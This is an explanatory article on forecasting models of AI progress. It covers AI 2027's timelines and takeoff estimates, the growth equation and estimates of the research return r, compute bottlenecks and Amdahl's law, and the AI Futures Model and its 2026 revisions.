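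The AI 2027 team clarified the text but didn't accept that it had implied the estimates came directly from the fitted curve. The write-up explained that the estimates departed from the fit because METR had reported no new RE-Bench record in the first quarter of 2025. It also showed different ranges for different forecasters, which couldn't all have come directly from one curve.

The stated reason, a quarter without a new record, doesn't explain the two forecasters' dates very well. It is a reason to expect a later date than the fit gives, and Lifland's median was later, but Jurkovic's most likely date was in the second half of 2025, before the fit's entire 80% range.

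The clarification did not change the forecast, because the program used the same ranges before and after it. Using the fit in the simulation would have made Lifland's forecast several months earlier and Jurkovic's slightly later. According to titotal, Lifland's median wait was 1.8 years and Jurkovic's was about one year, while the fit gave a date around the middle of 2026.

titotal's broader objection was that the RE-Bench step served no purpose. The forecasters had to guess the time horizon, the doubling time and the research speed-up at some future date, when they could have started from METR's measurements of existing AIs. The authors largely agreed. They had designed the step before METR published its time horizons and kept it partly because they were short of time, and they left it out of the model that replaced this one.

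## Takeoff models and the formula for self-accelerating software research

The AI 2027 timelines model forecasts only up to the arrival of a superhuman coder. Takeoff models cover the period after that, in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability. Most of them rely on the same equation, in which better software lets AI do more research and more research produces better software. This loop speeds up if a number called r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Some published estimates of r are above 1 and others are below it.

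### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ ÷ A^β

- A is software efficiency. If it doubles, the same result takes half the computation.
- I is the research effort at a given time, such as the number of researchers.
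- λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. At 1, twice as many make progress twice as fast. Below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work.
- β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find.
- θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The ratio λ/β is r. If λ is 1, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Suppose researchers have put in 1,000 person-years so far and r is 1.2. Software efficiency will double 1.2 times over the next 1,000 person-years, and 1.2 more times over the 2,000 person-years after that.

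A human workforce of constant size therefore makes slower and slower progress. But once AI does all the research, the workforce grows with the software, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before, and twice as many researchers share the work. With λ at 1, the length of each doubling relative to the previous one is:

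2^(1/r) ÷ 2

When r is 1.2, the effort rises 1.78-fold while the workforce doubles, so each doubling takes 11% less time than the last. When r is 0.8, the effort rises 2.38-fold and each doubling takes 19% longer. The table shows how long ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) take if the first takes one unit of time.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
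|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | 17,900 units |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 24.6 units |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 units |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 units |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 3.4 units |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 2.5 units |

If the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings take about a year and a half when r is 1.2 and just over six years when r is 0.8.

The plausible range of r matters more than its central value. Raising a best guess from 1.2 to 1.3 lowers the result by less than one unit. But a forecaster who thinks 0.8 and 1.6, which also average 1.2, are equally likely should expect either 24.6 units or 4.0, not the 6.3 that a single run at 1.2 gives.

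Lowering λ to 0.4 makes extra researchers help less and brings the times for high and low r closer together. Ten doublings then take 8.2 units at an r of 1.2 and 13.9 at an r of 0.8. The threshold for r is still 1.

### Whether growth has to reach infinity

With an r of 1.2, infinitely many doublings fit into 9.2 units of time. The curve has almost the same shape as AI 2027's superexponential time horizons, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this singularity comes partly from the functional form. When the rate of improvement is proportional to a power of A, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. If the rate is instead proportional to A × log A, growth is still faster than exponential but does not reach infinity in a finite time.

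Ord's main objection is that the equation treats improvement as continuous, when developers have to design, train and deploy each new system before it can help build the next. He calls the time taken by one round of this loop the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period, so the curve can't reach infinity however much each round adds. Ord thinks growth would probably accelerate while AI takes over the research, settle into a fast exponential once the loop can't get any shorter, and eventually level off.

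This objection has less force over a limited number of doublings. If the first doubling takes a year and r is 1.2, the tenth takes about four months, which leaves time to train a new system. The twentieth takes about six weeks, and by then the length of a training run could well limit the pace.

Ord also points out that the usual model describes an explosion in efficiency rather than intelligence, because A measures how efficiently AI can do a researcher's work. AI could also improve the quality of that work, so he regards the model as something of a lower bound.

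His notation could cause an input error. He defines r as 1 + λ − β, so when λ is 1, an r of 1.2 under Erdil and colleagues' definition is 1.17 under his. The threshold is 1 under both definitions, but other values aren't interchangeable.

### How researchers have estimated r

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This works if both have grown steadily for a long time. Erdil and colleagues also developed statistical methods that allow for random fluctuations and sudden jumps. One of their cases is Stockfish, an open-source chess program with detailed records since 2013. Its efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added neural networks. They estimate that r for Stockfish is about 0.83.

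Estimates for AI itself are mostly higher. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, studied computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the uncertainty includes values below 1. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, used similar historical data in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They concluded that r could well be above 1, but the evidence was too weak to be sure.

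Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, used this uncertainty to forecast takeoff. They simulated progress after AI has automated AI research, holding compute constant and drawing r from a range of 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2. They estimated about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of recent AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten years into the same period.

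The range is wide mainly because nobody has good measurements of either quantity. Research effort on chess could mean the few people working on the best programs or everyone who works on game-playing software, and in a new field the narrow count often grows much faster. A count of researchers also leaves out the growing compute they use for experiments. Erdil and colleagues report that often no available measure of effort fits the data significantly better than assuming effort has no effect.

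A simple calculation shows how much the choice of data matters. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list several estimates of how fast AI algorithms improve, and cite growth of two- to threefold a year in the staff of leading companies. Dividing the logarithms of those growth factors gives these values of r:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r if research effort doubles each year | r if research effort triples each year |
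|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small training runs) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (the largest training runs) | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold (initial training only) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of development) | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10-fold (all stages of development) | 3.3 | 2.1 |

The values cover nearly the same range as Davidson and Houlden's, although every row uses a published estimate and the same formula.

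Other models use these estimates. *GATE* (2025), the paper on Epoch AI's economic model, takes an r of 1.25 from Erdil and colleagues. It sets λ to 0.4 and divides by 1.25 to get a β of 0.32. But a few lines later, its calculation of θ uses a λ of 0.14. With that λ and the same β, r would be 0.44, and progress would slow sharply instead of speeding up. The mismatch may be only a slip in the write-up, but anyone rebuilding the model from the paper would have to work out which λ to use.

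### When research also needs compute

So far, research effort has meant only people or AI systems doing the thinking. AI researchers also test ideas by running experiments, and a company can't get more chips just by improving its software. Economists combine two inputs like these with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

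F is effective research effort, K is research compute, L is cognitive labour from people and AI, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either limits F.

Suppose the two inputs have equal weight, and AI multiplies cognitive labour by 1,000 while compute stays the same.

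| σ | Increase in effective research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| Close to 0 | Almost none |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when software progress would accelerate without limit if the supply of compute is fixed. Expressed in terms of r, their conditions are:

- If σ is above 1, r must be above 1, as before.
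- If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by the weight on labour must be above 1. With equal weights, r must be above 2.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that each improvement makes the next one easier to find.

Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, because it would let a fixed number of human researchers produce an intelligence explosion without AI. A σ below 1 would therefore make the estimates of r nearly irrelevant to whether software alone can keep accelerating.

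### Two opposite answers from the same data

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how AI companies responded to changing prices. When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace labour with compute will buy much more compute per employee. They collected figures on staff, wages, compute and the rental price of chips for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

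| What counts as the compute input | Estimate of σ | Standard error, allowing for errors in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of research compute | 2.58 | 0.66 |
| Number of experiments close to the size of the largest training runs | −0.10 | 0.42 |

The first estimate implies that a company with enough AI researchers could overcome a shortage of compute, while the second implies that it couldn't. The second estimate is negative, which is impossible for σ in this model, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

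The results differ because compute became cheaper while experiments became more expensive. If compute becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training runs grow 100-fold, for example, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much as before. Over the period, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. Judged by the falling price of compute, this suggests that they were using it to replace labour. But if the price of experiments rose faster than wages, it suggests that companies needed experiments and couldn't replace them with more staff.

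Neither version is clearly right. The raw compute version has better data, but adding the size of training runs to the analysis completely changed the result, which shouldn't have happened if that version were correct. The experiments version has a serious weakness in its data. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, so they assumed that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. They warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio actually changed a lot.

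Later figures show how uncertain that ratio is. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. A wrong ratio wouldn't affect either estimate of σ if it stayed the same over time, but nobody has published the data needed to check this.

It is also unclear how large experiments must be. Whitfill and Wu's model includes a factor for how well researchers can predict large-scale results from small tests, and they hold it constant. If AI systems became much better than people at this, the same chips would support more useful experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. It concludes that limited data rule out a software-only explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training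 runs, but that it is unclear whether they must.

### AI 2027's takeoff forecast

The takeoff forecast that accompanied AI 2027 didn't use r explicitly. It estimated how long each step would take human researchers working without AI, and how many times faster research would go with AI. After the superhuman coder come three more milestones: an AI that matches the best human at all AI research, one that is far better than any human at AI research, and superintelligence, which is far better than people at every cognitive task.

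The last column below is a simplified calculation that assumes the research speed-up multiplier rises by a constant factor per unit of progress within each step.

| Step | Human-only duration | Multiplier at start and end | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months |
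| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months |

AI therefore does about 118 years' worth of human research in ten months. The interpolation error in the timelines model would change the first step here by only about 2%, and the others by less, because the multipliers start so far above 1.

As in the growth equation, research in the forecast speeds up while the problems get harder. Each step would take humans about five times as long as the one before, but the speed multiplier at the start of each step rises fivefold and then tenfold, so the steps get shorter. No data on past AI research include multipliers anywhere near 250. The forecasters had to estimate these values by judgement, and a takeoff of less than a year depends on them.

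### Whether the slowest step limits the total

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), the software engineer Steve Newman objects that speed-ups this large require AI to accelerate nearly every part of research. Amdahl's law comes from computer engineering. If a share s of the work stays at its old speed and the rest goes m times faster, the overall speed-up is:

1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ m)

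However large m becomes, the total speedup can't exceed 1/s. If a tenth of the work still goes at human speed, research can go at most ten times as fast. The same limit gives the largest share of work that could stay at human speed for each of AI 2027's multipliers, if everything else took no time.

| Overall multiplier | Largest share still at human speed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 20% |
| 25 | 4% |
| 250 | 0.4% |
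| 2,000 | 0.05% |

At a multiplier of 250, a year of ordinary progress takes about a day and a half, so waiting a week for a training run to finish would lose nearly five years of progress. If just 1% of the 118 years of work had to happen at human speed, it would add 14 months, extending a ten-month takeoff to two years.

AI 2027's multipliers describe the overall speed of progress, so they should already allow for bottlenecks, and lowering them for bottlenecks would count the bottlenecks twice. This doesn't show that the multipliers are realistic, however. The forecasters still need a reason to think that almost no part of the research would stay slow.

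A stronger reply is that Amdahl's law treats the list of tasks as fixed, but researchers can change how they work. If experiments are slow, a company with abundant AI labour could design each one more carefully, run smaller ones, or choose projects that need fewer. If compute stays fixed, labour rises m-fold and s is the weight on compute, the production function with σ = 0.5 is Amdahl's formula. Any σ below 1 puts a similar ceiling on the speed-up, and a σ above 1 removes it, so Newman's objection depends on the value of σ, which Whitfill and Wu couldn't settle.

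The share of research tasks that only humans can do could also keep shrinking. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* divides AI research into many complementary tasks, some of which AI can't do at first. Making AI cheaper or faster helps only with the tasks it can already do, so the benefit runs out when the human tasks become the limit. Making AI more capable lets it take over some of those tasks, which raises the limit. A takeoff can therefore continue despite Amdahl's law if AI learns the remaining tasks quickly enough.

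AI Futures Project's later *AI Futures Model* (2025) moves part of the way from AI 2027 towards Newman's position. It assumes smaller research speed-ups before AI has fully automated coding. It also includes a limited supply of compute for experiments, so further gains in coding matter less and less. A fast takeoff in this model usually requires AI to improve quickly at research taste, which includes choosing research directions and learning as much as possible from each experiment. With Lifland's inputs, the model gives a 26% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence in less than a year. He raises this to 30% in his own forecast, partly because companies could move to research that needs less compute. The automated coder isn't identical to AI 2027's superhuman coder, but he now thinks a takeoff as fast as AI 2027's is less likely than a slower one.

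### The strength of the loop in 2026

By September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues had enough data for a rough check on whether AI research was already accelerating itself. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue with no growth in human labour or training compute. It requires the product of three quantities to be above 1:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to better algorithms

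They put the first quantity, r, at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been growing about threefold a year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, and estimate from past AI systems that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds 0.065 points. With r at 1, each extra point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1 ÷ 0.065, or about 15%, for the loop to sustain itself.

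They estimate that the actual figure is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of 9% per point, while 15% per point would have meant more than a ninefold gain. The fourfold figure is probably too high, since the engineers were judging their own productivity and labour is only one part of research.

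This result depends heavily on r, because the threshold is inversely proportional to it. The tenfold estimate of yearly algorithmic progress implies an r of 2.1, which lowers the threshold to about 7%, so the same 9% would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. The conclusion changes once r passes about 1.8, which is within the range of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. If productivity had risen from twofold to fourfold over the last four points alone, the recent gain would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold even with r at 1. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is probably rising. They cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This shows that OpenAI relies far more on AI for research than before, but it doesn't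 measure how much faster the research goes.

The calculation may also overstate the strength of the feedback loop. It assumes that better algorithms and more compute are interchangeable, but Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many algorithmic improvements help mainly in very large training runs. If so, AI could discover better algorithms faster than companies could build the computers needed to benefit from them. Some software also has little room for improvement. If a piece of code already runs at half the maximum speed the hardware allows, AI can at most double its speed. Progress might then come in spurts, with AI exhausting the easy improvements before it can make the harder ones.

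The calculation also leaves out a feedback loop that would strengthen the effect, in which more capable AI earns more money and the company spends it on chips. This loop is slower, because building data centres takes longer than changing software, but it could relieve the compute shortage that might otherwise stop a takeoff driven by software alone.

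## How rebuilding the AI 2027 model moved its dates

In December 2025, the AI 2027 forecasters replaced their timelines and takeoff models with a single program, the AI Futures Model. It puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the old timelines model did. AI Futures Project reports that better modelling changed its forecasters' views more than new evidence did. The next revision, in April 2026, moved their forecasts about a year and a half earlier.

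### From effective compute to an automated coder

The new model's first milestone is the automated coder, an AI so good at coding that an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. This milestone is easier to reach than AI 2027's superhuman coder because its speed and cost requirements are weaker.

The model measures progress in effective compute, and uses time horizons only to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. One of the authors explains the procedure in the discussion under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. The model starts from METR's trend in 80% time horizons by date. It estimates how fast effective compute would be growing if people did all the research, and uses that rate to convert the trend into one of horizons against effective compute. It then extends the converted trend to the horizon that the forecaster thinks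 an automated coder needs, and reads off the effective compute at that point.

The program then draws an S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each level of effective compute. The forecaster's estimate of how much AI helps with coding today fixes one point on the curve, and full automation at the automated coder's level fixes another. More automation means more coding labour, which speeds up research through a version of the growth equation from the previous section. Research effort in that equation is now a product:

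research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Experiment throughput depends on coding labour and on the compute available for experiments. The model combines the two with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87, so extra coding labour makes up for only part of a shortage of compute. It also assumes that quadrupling the coding labour working in parallel only about doubles the speed of the work.

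### Research taste and the path to superintelligence

Once AI does all the coding, further progress depends mainly on research taste. Under the model's default settings, a researcher in the top 0.1% gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and AI replaces each human researcher it surpasses. When its taste matches the best human's, the company no longer needs human researchers.

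From then on, AI improves itself until it is superintelligent. In this model, an AI is superintelligent when its lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional at virtually every cognitive task. To estimate how fast research taste will improve, the forecasters looked at how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures. The model extends this pattern far above the human range. Commenting on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Thomas Kwa of METR calculated that a researcher nine standard deviations above the median would have ideas about 50 times as good, and wrote that he had no idea whether this was right.

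Let m be the number of times research taste doubles when effective compute doubles once. As before, β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If nothing but taste improves, the length of each doubling of research speed relative to the last is:

2^(β/m − 1)

This is the previous section's formula with r equal to m/β. Lifland's median values of 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m give 1.21, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the one before. AI 2027 had used r values of 1.56 and 2.77 to set some of the durations in its takeoff forecast. With those values, each doubling takes between 64% and 78% as long as the one before.

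Doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations with Lifland's inputs. Because growth in compute also contributes, a takeoff is possible even with a weak feedback loop. In the median simulation, superintelligence arrives five years after the automated coder. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect a shorter gap, with medians of two years and 18 months, partly because AI could also speed up chip design and production, which the model leaves out.

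### What the forecasters kept and dropped

The forecasters kept METR's time horizons, a required horizon chosen by judgement, and a curve on which later doublings are easier. They also still adjust the model's result afterwards. Lifland's median for an automated coder was late 2030 in the model, but he moved it to mid-2032 in his own forecast, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and a possible shortage of training data.

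The rebuilt model drops the benchmarks-and-gaps method, including its RE-Bench step, and the interpolation of research speed-ups, which had contained the coding error. It now derives speed-ups from the automation of coding tasks and improvements in research taste. One adjustable ratio replaces the random choice between three growth curves. The takeoff part no longer uses guesses about how many decades each step would take human researchers, and it lets the company's supply of compute keep growing.

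### Where the five years came from

AI Futures Project measured the change by using both the old time-horizon method and the new model to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, with Lifland's inputs set to their medians. The old method gives January 2027 with superexponential growth and September 2028 with exponential growth. The new model gives December 2031, about five years after the first date and three and a quarter years after the second. AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference as follows.

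| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| New input estimates, mostly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in compute and research staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need compute as well as labour | 1 year |

Only 0.6 years of this, about an eighth of the total, clearly comes from new evidence that 80% horizons had grown more slowly than the old inputs predicted. The authors add that this figure leaves out Claude Opus 4.5's strong result at 50% success. The slower growth in compute and staff is harder to classify because it is a revised projection rather than a measurement.

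The two-year item arises because the old model ignored diminishing returns to software research and assumed larger speed-ups in the years before the superhuman coder. The coding error explains half of the difference in speed-ups. The other half was a modelling choice, since the formula Lifland meant to use was also more optimistic than the new model.

The comparison starts from the old model as published in April 2025, so the five-year shift includes corrections for faults the forecasters had already acknowledged. Those corrections had moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The new model's median for a superhuman coder is about 2032, so the rebuilding itself added a little under three years.

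### The ratio between successive doublings

The most influential input is the ratio of the growth in effective compute needed for each doubling of the time horizon to the growth needed for the previous doubling. This ratio is 0.92 by default and 1 for exponential growth.

| Settings | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's settings | 2029 |
| Kokotajlo's settings, ratio 1 | 2034 |
| Kokotajlo's settings, ratio 1, present doubling time of 4 months | 2030 |
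| Website's original settings, ratio 0.99 | January 2040 |
| Website's original settings, present doubling time of 9.5 months | December 2039 |

In the last two rows, raising the ratio from 0.92 to 0.99 delays the date about as much as lengthening the present doubling time from 5.5 to 9.5 months. When the ratio is 1, the automated coder arrives in 2049 according to METR and in 2042 according to another user of the website.

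These dates are so late partly because the time horizon grows exponentially in effective compute rather than in time. Lifland's median requirement for an automated coder is an 80% horizon of 125 working years, which is 17.7 doublings above Claude Opus 4.6's 70 minutes. At a steady 5.5 months each, those doublings would take until early 2034. But in the model, compute and staff grow more slowly in later years, so each doubling takes longer. If each doubling takes 8% less time than the last, all 17.7 finish in mid-2030, before most of that slowdown.

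Kokotajlo's settings are less sensitive because he required a horizon of only three years, which is 5.4 fewer doublings. He also doubted that changing only the ratio makes sense. Someone who expects exponential growth understands a very long horizon differently and might choose a much lower requirement. The 2049 date is therefore a poor guide to what such a person should forecast, but it shows how much the default date depends on the ratio.

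### Objections to anchoring the model on time horizons

Kwa argued in February 2026 that nobody can define time horizons well enough to estimate this ratio. His simpler model for METR uses neither time horizons nor research taste, and in it AI never fully automates the research. It still gives late 2032 for 99% automation, and he concludes that the AI Futures Model's results are fairly robust to simplification. The agreement is only modest support for that conclusion, because he based his inputs on educated guesses from other timeline models and from people he asked. One of the AI Futures authors replied that Kwa's model was implausibly confident about automation before 2040.

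A commenter under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* made the more basic objection that the arguments for superexponential growth concern how ability translates into a METR score. They don't show that ability itself will grow faster, or that an automated coder needs less of it. Yet in the model, a steeper horizon curve lowers the effective compute needed for an automated coder. Lifland replied that a very long horizon is direct evidence that an AI is an automated coder. This is sound if the required horizon is right, but the forecast then depends on a reliable link between METR's tasks and company work at horizons nobody has measured.

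Another commenter thought a straight line over time would be a safer guide than a curve that depends on investment, and cited computer chips, whose performance had tracked time better than spending. Others replied with a 2013 study of 62 technologies, which found that costs tracked cumulative production slightly better than time, though the two were close because production usually grows exponentially as well. titotal wanted the new model tested against real data, and thought METR's plain exponential had held up better than AI 2027's superexponential curve.

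### What the press reported

In January 2026, AI Futures Project objected to coverage of the new model in the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, *Inc.*, the *Daily Mirror* and the *Washington Post*. Three had implied that the authors were once confident of a milestone in 2027. Four had presented the date on the model's website as Kokotajlo's, although it came from Lifland's inputs. The site explained this, but the authors switched the default to Kokotajlo's inputs to avoid confusion.

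Some articles compared the forecasters' old most likely year with the new model's date at median inputs. The forecasters accepted some of the blame, because they hadn't prominently displayed their old medians or their new most likely year. Lifland told AXRP that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, so its date stayed the same while the forecasts changed.

The length of the delay depends on which statistic is compared with its earlier value. AGI here means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

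| Statistic | April 2025 | December 2025 or January 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years |
| Superhuman coder, median of Lifland's simulations | August 2027 | About 2032 | About 5 years |
| Superhuman coder, Lifland's median inputs | January 2027 | December 2031 | 5 years |

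The forecasters' record of their past views also shows how the models influenced them. In mid-2024, before he had any of these models, Lifland's median for AGI was 2035. It fell to 2032 that December, when early versions of the AI 2027 model gave shorter timelines than he expected and AI scored well on RE-Bench, and then to 2031 when the model was finished. It rose to 2033 after the corrections and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. Early results from the new model returned it to 2035.

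Kokotajlo's median had moved much further before he worked on AI 2027. It was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by November 2020.

### The April 2026 update

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AGI also came forward by about a year and a half. The forecasters made two main changes to the inputs:

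- The present doubling time of METR's horizons fell from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.
- Kokotajlo's required horizon for an automated coder fell from three years to one.

A simplified calculation separates the two effects. It starts from Opus 4.6's 70-minute time horizon in February 2026, assumes each doubling takes 8% less time than the last, and leaves out every other part of the model.

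| Doubling time | Required horizon | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years | 44 months | October 2029 |
| 5.5 months | 1 year | 41 months | June 2029 |
| 4 months | 3 years | 32 months | October 2028 |
| 4 months | 1 year | 30 months | July 2028 |

The first and last dates match Kokotajlo's old and new medians, but probably partly by luck, because the calculation ignores both AI's help with research and the slowdown in compute. Most of the shift comes from the doubling time. Cutting the required horizon to a third removes 1.6 doublings. These would take about six months at a steady four months each, but on the curve they take less than three because the last doublings are the shortest.

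New data only partly explains the shorter doubling time. The authors gave three reasons for it: newly tested AIs had kept to the fast trend since 2024, METR's new set of tasks showed a faster trend than the old one, and they had reanalysed the existing results. Kokotajlo lowered the requirement as a matter of judgement, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The same AI therefore influenced both inputs. That isn't double counting in itself, since the speed of a trend and the level it must reach are separate questions. But if METR's tasks overstate Opus 4.6's abilities, both changes are too large.

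A commenter thought recent progress was a temporary effect of expensive new training methods. Lifland replied in December that the 5.5-month figure already allowed for that possibility because it was slower than the recent trend. Kokotajlo had also expected growth to return to its long-run rate. The April figures no longer include most of this allowance.

The forecasters also cited evidence from outside the model. Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, was earning $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release, and some researchers at AI companies were standing by even earlier dates for automated AI research.

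Kokotajlo and Lifland still differed by two years. Lifland wrote in a comment for AI Futures Project that the largest reason outside the inputs is intuition, since progress in coding agents makes 2027 or 2028 feel right to Kokotajlo but too early to Lifland. An outside forecaster who compared his own dates with theirs under *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) first placed himself between the two. After more careful thought, he found he was close to Lifland and said his views weren't stable on reflection.

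### Two more anchors in August

On 16 August 2026, AI Futures Project published an update that made the model less dependent on time horizons. The program could now estimate the effective compute for an automated coder in three ways: from time horizons, from AI companies' revenue, and from coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. Each author weights the three methods, and the program combines the results. The update moved the forecasts only slightly earlier. By early October, the group had published no newer timelines update.

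The authors trust uplift most. They assume that the part of it that comes from AI, which is uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. This is the quantity Lifland had meant to interpolate in the old model. The simple version of the method is:

time to an automated coder = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the required uplift at 20 and the doubling time at 5 months. The gap is then a factor of 19, or 4.2 doublings, which take 21 months. The next table changes one of his inputs at a time and counts from the date of the update.

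| Change | Doublings | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift is 4, as Anthropic's staff reported | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift is 1.04, roughly his lower bound | 8.9 | April 2030 |
| Required uplift is 32, as in the full model | 5.0 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time is 3.6 months, from adjusted staff surveys | 4.2 | November 2027 |

None of these changes moves the date by more than two years, whereas changing the ratio in the time-horizon method moves it by well over a decade. Two working years of disagreement is still a lot for a wait of 21 months, and the data are weak. METR's own study found uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, but it may have understated the effect because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Surveys have the opposite problem, because people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds them up. Kokotajlo points out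 that a constant bias wouldn't affect the doubling time. A bias that grew as the tools improved and people became more enthusiastic would affect it.

The revenue method extrapolates the relationship between the leading AI company's annual revenue and the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The method also relies on a guess about how much a company would be earning when it first has an automated coder. It assumes that revenue growth will slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year, from Anthropic's recent tenfold.

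All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. But the methods aren't fully independent, because the same person guessed the inputs to each. The update acknowledges that its authors may have unintentionally steered towards their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift method before he set his. Brendan Halstead, the update's third author, thought the model was overconfident and lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

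The August update also corrected two simplifications that had made the model too fast:

- The program had treated today's rate of progress as what people would achieve without AI. As AI began to help noticeably, this understated how much effective compute was growing behind each doubling of the time horizon. If a doubling really takes threefold growth and the program counts only 2.5-fold, for example, it reaches the automated coder too soon.
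- The program had let companies benefit from better algorithms immediately, without training a new AI first. Adding the training time makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

The August dates are also hard to compare with earlier ones because they are now based on the assumption that AI develops as fast as technically possible, with no deliberate slowdown. The model's documentation had implied that the earlier forecasts allowed for a slowdown, but some authors had been leaving it out.

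### Grading progress against AI 2027

AI Futures Project also compares events with the AI 2027 scenario. It lists the scenario's measurable predictions, estimates how far reality has moved towards each, and combines the results into an overall pace. It put that pace at roughly 65% of the scenario's speed in April and at 70–90% in August.

The pace of progress relative to the story can be converted into a date. The story reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take 35 months and arrive in March 2028, which agrees with the April update's forecast of 2028 for an automated coder. At 75%, it would arrive in October 2027. The August update gives mid-2027, presumably because the easier milestone comes earlier in the story.

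The rise from 65% partly reflects changes in how the authors measured progress. In August they removed old predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025 and compute in late 2025, and graded public and internal AI systems separately. They had also lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research when the story began, which reduced the measured pace for research speed-ups.

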